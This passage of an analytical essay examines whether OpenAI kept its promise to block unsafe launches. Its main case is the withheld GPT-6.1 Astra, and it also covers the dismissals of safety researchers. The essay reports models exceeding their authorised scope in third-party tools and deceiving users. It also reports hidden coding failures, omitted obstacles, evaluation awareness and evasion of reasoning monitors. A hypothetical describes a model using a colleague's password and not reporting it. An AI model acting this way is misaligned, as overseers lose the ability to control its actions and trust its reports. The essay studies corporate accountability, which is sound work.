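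California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of any law. In April 2025, a tester who thought HH was too flattering would probably have had no violation to report. But if OpenAI publicly claimed to follow the rewritten promise and secretly did not, a tester might reasonably believe the company was deceiving consumers, and a report to the FTC or attorney general could qualify for protection.

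In June 2024 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which is reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. SB 53 has since provided for anonymous reports inside the company, but not for a protected channel to an independent organisation. That omission mattered in the dispute over the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed.

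### The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals

News of the dismissals broke on 1 October 2026. OpenAI said publicly that an investigation had found that Korbak, Wang and Balesni had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as insisting that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics. Nolan relays a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has good reason to keep secret.

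The three researchers describe different situations. Korbak, OpenAI's contact for METR after the Hugging Face attack, says the company told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He and his colleagues write in their letter that he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

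Wang's case concerned access to an executive's email. She says OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She says she then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three also deny leaking information about Astra to the press. They say they had no chance to respond to a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board.

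Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may be unable to publish details without revealing the information it wants to protect, but it has not published even a general account of what each person did. The researchers have given more detail, though they have an interest in how the story looks. Some of the disagreement may come from unclear rules. Korbak and colleagues admit that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, so both sides may sincerely believe they followed the rules. An independent investigator could compare the policies in force on each date with the messages the researchers sent.

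Even if the researchers' account is accurate, the law may not help them. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI whom Nolan quotes, knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside AI safety groups. He thinks there probably should not be one, although he has not taken a position on whether the dismissals were justified. A regulator usually has legal duties to protect confidential information, while a private group may have none. But evaluators such as METR may understand a technical warning much better than an attorney general's office. Giving embedded evaluators official access would partly resolve this conflict, provided the company told staff in writing what they could share.

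The dispute was not about a launch, and none of the three is publicly known to have lost their job for trying to stop one. An earlier dismissal comes closer to that. Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026) reports that in January OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who led product policy and had opposed plans to let ChatGPT produce more explicit content. OpenAI cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation Beiermeister calls "absolutely false".

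Testers may become more cautious whether or not these dismissals were justified, because they cannot see why the company acted. OpenAI could reduce that fear by adding a clause to the rewritten promise. For a year after testers, including contractors, recorded "not ready", the company would need the Safety and Security Committee's approval to dismiss them or drop them from future tests, and would have to give them written reasons. OpenAI could still suspend a tester's access immediately if it suspected them of stealing documents, but it would have to show its evidence to people who did not manage the launch.

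## Was the promise kept when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. This is the clearest public case of OpenAI blocking a launch since it promised in May 2025 to block launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals". The decision fits the promise, because the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. But there is no public evidence that OpenAI relied on testers' impressions, so the case is weak evidence of what it would do if a model scored well and only the testers were uneasy.

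### What was wrong with the model

The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, drawing on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Kanchwala summarises the Journal's report in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. OpenAI had built the model to handle complex tasks with less human supervision, and expected to offer it in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. Jain said it was worse than the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting its work back to users.

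Suppose a user asks a model to fix an error on a company's website, and the repair needs a database that the user has not given it permission to open. A model that stays within its scope would stop and ask for permission. Another might find a colleague's password in an old file and use it to open the database. If it then reported only that it had fixed the error, the user would not know that it had used the password.

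Ray similarly reports Jain as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and did more than it was asked to without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that it took these unrequested actions in third-party tools and services.

Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had also improved by becoming more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The improvement and the fault may be connected, since a model that keeps trying after it meets an obstacle has more opportunities to get around a restriction. Jain judged that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

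GPT-6 Astra may have been a demanding comparison. When it launched on 3 September, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol and drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore have been worse than GPT-6 Astra and still better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders cannot tell whether this was the case without the scores, but if it was, OpenAI withheld a model that behaved better than one it had recently been selling, which would count in its favour.

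### What is known about the bar

The Journal's report did not identify the two evaluations, but they may be among those in the GPT-6 Astra system card, published 25 days earlier. OpenAI had tested whether that model obeyed restrictions, including warnings, and had run two deception tests, "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool". GPT-6.1 Astra probably fell short on tests of this kind, but nobody outside the company knows which ones or by how much.

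OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not set a passing mark for truthful reporting either, because it tracks dangerous capabilities such as hacking. The closest OpenAI comes to publishing one is in its September safety overview, where it mentions "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for Astra and similar models. OpenAI did not say there how bad a result has to be to block a model. The process also governs use inside the company, and it is not publicly known whether GPT-6.1 Astra passed it or whether staff kept using the model after September.

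OpenAI based its decision to withhold the model at least partly on measurements, and probably partly on judgement. Someone had to decide how much worse than GPT-6 Astra was too much, and whether the extra persistence made up for it. Beaumont also reports that OpenAI's researchers had voiced concerns, which may have come from reading test results, working with the model, or both. OpenAI has not disclosed a passing mark, so the decision looks more like a judgement of measured evidence than the automatic result of a failed test.

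Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collects responses from academics, who mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. That is a good argument for withholding it, but regulators publish the distance in which a car must stop and an independent laboratory can measure it, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra has no equivalent standard or test. Baronchelli acknowledged that the released information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, called the decision "great news" but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make such choices.

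### What OpenAI released next

OpenAI kept launching models. It updated two smaller ones, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 7 October and published a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. On 17 November it published the card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models are better at professional work, coding and using a computer, and they cost less.

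Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews the November card, in which OpenAI found that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a report in The New Stack that GPT-6.2 Astra hid failures in its coding work twice as often when OpenAI tested it. Owen points out that the headline leaves out what the model was compared with. The underlying rate also matters, since a rise from 1% to 2% is much less worrying than one from 20% to 40%.

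This looks a lot like one of the two faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra seven weeks earlier. There are several possible explanations. GPT-6.2 Astra may report its work more truthfully than GPT-6.1 Astra did, even if less truthfully than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have objected to the combination of poor reporting and unauthorised actions, and GPT-6.2 Astra may have only the first fault. Or OpenAI may have lowered its standard for release.

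Scores for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same test would help a great deal in judging whether OpenAI kept its promise. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-6 Astra hid failures in 5% of tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra in 10%. If GPT-6.1 Astra hid them in 20%, OpenAI could have applied the same limit, somewhere between 10% and 20%, when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra. If the figure was 8%, OpenAI released a model that did worse on this test than the one it had withheld, and would need to explain why. OpenAI is not known to have published the score for GPT-6.1 Astra.

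Even without the scores, OpenAI seems unlikely to have had a rule against releasing any model that reported its work less truthfully than its predecessor. Such a rule would apparently have required it to withhold GPT-6.2 Astra as well.

Using the previous model as the bar also lets small declines add up, which a fixed limit would prevent. If a company let each new model hide failures 10% more often than the last, the rate would rise by 61% over five releases, although no single step looked alarming.

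Mowshowitz argues that even equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the models' tasks to become harder. The November card gives some support to his expectation about tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily fix the underlying problem.

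OpenAI may have improved its tests after it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The September card listed "Coding Deception". In October, the card for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) update listed "Blocker Deception" in the same place, as did OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November. This could be a new test or a new name for an old one. If OpenAI wrote it because of what staff saw in GPT-6.1 Astra, it turned a known fault into a measurement, as it had with sycophancy after the GPT-4o update.

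OpenAI also deserves credit for publishing results that made its new product look worse. Besides the omitted obstacles, it disclosed that the 6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and that it had responded by adjusting what the models refuse. These disclosures kept its May 2025 promise to explain known limitations. Whether the release also honoured the promise to block launches depends on what testers thought of GPT-6.2 Astra, and their views are not public.

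### Six questions about the decision

The six questions that exposed gaps in companies' written commitments also help to sort what is known about this decision.

| Question | Status | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| **What triggered the refusal?** | Partly answered | The model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on scope and on reporting its work. The size of the decline is not public. |
| **What evidence counted?** | Partly answered | Two unnamed evaluations counted, and researchers had voiced concerns. It is not known whether anyone's general impression of the model mattered. |
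| **Who decided?** | Unknown | Jain explained the decision. It is not known who made it, or whether the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee took part. |
| **What did OpenAI then do?** | Answered | It cancelled the October launch and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. |
| **What exceptions were available?** | Unknown | OpenAI has not disclosed what would have justified releasing the model anyway. |
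| **What did OpenAI disclose?** | Partly answered | It confirmed the decision and described the faults in general terms, but is not known to have released the scores or an internal decision document. |

OpenAI's description of the faults may be accurate but incomplete, as drug companies' press releases often were when the FDA refused to approve a drug. Testers might have raised other concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, including some that also apply to models OpenAI has released.

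### Other reasons to withhold the model

OpenAI was under heavy public pressure that September. Its models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and another of its models had accessed a database belonging to Australia's health system. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company was moving resources towards safety. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a September staff meeting where Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. The meeting followed resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers.

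Such pressure could have made OpenAI more careful or just more anxious to look careful. If it became more careful, the refusal was sincere, but the company might decide differently once public attention moved on. There is some evidence that the concern was real, because a week before the refusal, OpenAI had said it would temporarily halt training its top models on tasks involving external tools, which GPT-6.1 Astra had reportedly misused.

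The refusal also came the day before AI executives met President Trump and their companies signed the White House accord. A company about to pledge caution would benefit from a recent example of it. But OpenAI's annual developer conference was on the same day as the meeting, and Gangwar notes that OpenAI could have announced GPT-6.1 Astra there, so it had an ordinary reason to decide by 28 September. The Journal's interview with Jain shows that OpenAI was willing to discuss the refusal, but not whether OpenAI had planned to announce it.

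OpenAI also released a better model, GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days after the refusal. The decision therefore delayed its next flagship by two and a half to seven weeks, depending on when in October it would have launched GPT-6.1 Astra. Its existing flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was less than a month old at the time of the refusal. If OpenAI already expected to have GPT-6.2 Astra ready by November, withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning a flagship with nothing to replace it. It is not publicly known whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a repaired version of the withheld model.

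A shortage of computing power is a less convincing explanation. Demand for GPT-6 Astra was so high in September that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. But OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, and it could have offered GPT-6.1 Astra to a limited number of customers.

Most likely, the faults were real and the circumstances made it easier for OpenAI to act on them. A company inventing a reason to delay would be unlikely to tell customers that its newest model was deceptive, especially when it wants them to trust its other models with their files and accounts. But OpenAI had little to lose by delaying, so its decision to withhold the model is weaker evidence of what it would do with more at stake.

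### How much one refusal should persuade

A rough calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much an outsider should learn from one blocked launch. Suppose a company that keeps its promise blocks 10% of its planned launches, while a company that ignores its promise blocks 2% for other reasons, such as weak results. If each planned 100 launches, the first would block 10 and the second 2, so 10 of the 12 blocked launches would come from the company that keeps its promise. If an observer starts out 50% confident that a company keeps its promise, seeing it block one launch should raise that confidence to 83%.

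Each launch without a refusal slightly lowers the observer's confidence that the company keeps its promise, because such a launch is only a little more likely from a company that ignores its promise. A company that keeps its promise has a 35% chance of making ten launches in a row without a refusal (0.9<sup>10</sup>), and one that ignores it has an 82% chance (0.98<sup>10</sup>). After ten such launches, the observer's confidence falls from 50% to 30%.

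The result changes if a company that ignores its promise sometimes withholds a model for publicity.

| Launches blocked by the company that ignores its promise | Confidence after one refusal | After ten launches and no refusal | After ten launches and one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, none for publicity | 83% | 30% | 68% |
| 5%, including 3% for publicity | 67% | 37% | 54% |
| 10%, including 8% for publicity | 50% | 50% | 50% |

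In the last row both companies refuse equally often, so the observer learns nothing from counting refusals. Which row applies also depends on timing. A company gains more from appearing cautious just before a White House meeting than in a quiet month, so an observer might use the first row for most refusals and the second for GPT-6.1 Astra. A refusal that gave up more would be more persuasive, because few companies would sacrifice their most important launch of the year for good publicity.

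The calculation also treats the promise as a single commitment, although OpenAI promised to act on both measurements and impressions. Suppose a company is initially equally likely to be one of three kinds. The first keeps the whole promise, blocking 6% of launches because of poor scores and 4% because of testers' impressions. The second also blocks 6% because of poor scores but always overrides uneasy testers. The third ignores the promise and blocks 2% of launches for other reasons, but claims the models scored poorly. The observer then learns that a company has withheld a model, citing poor scores.

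| Kind of company | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the whole promise | 33% | 43% |
| Acts on scores but overrides testers | 33% | 43% |
| Ignores the promise | 33% | 14% |

The refusal makes the third kind of company much less likely, but it doesn't help the observer choose between the other two. Only a case like the GPT-4o update could do that, where scores were good and users were happy but testers felt that something was off. OpenAI is not publicly known to have withheld a model in those circumstances.
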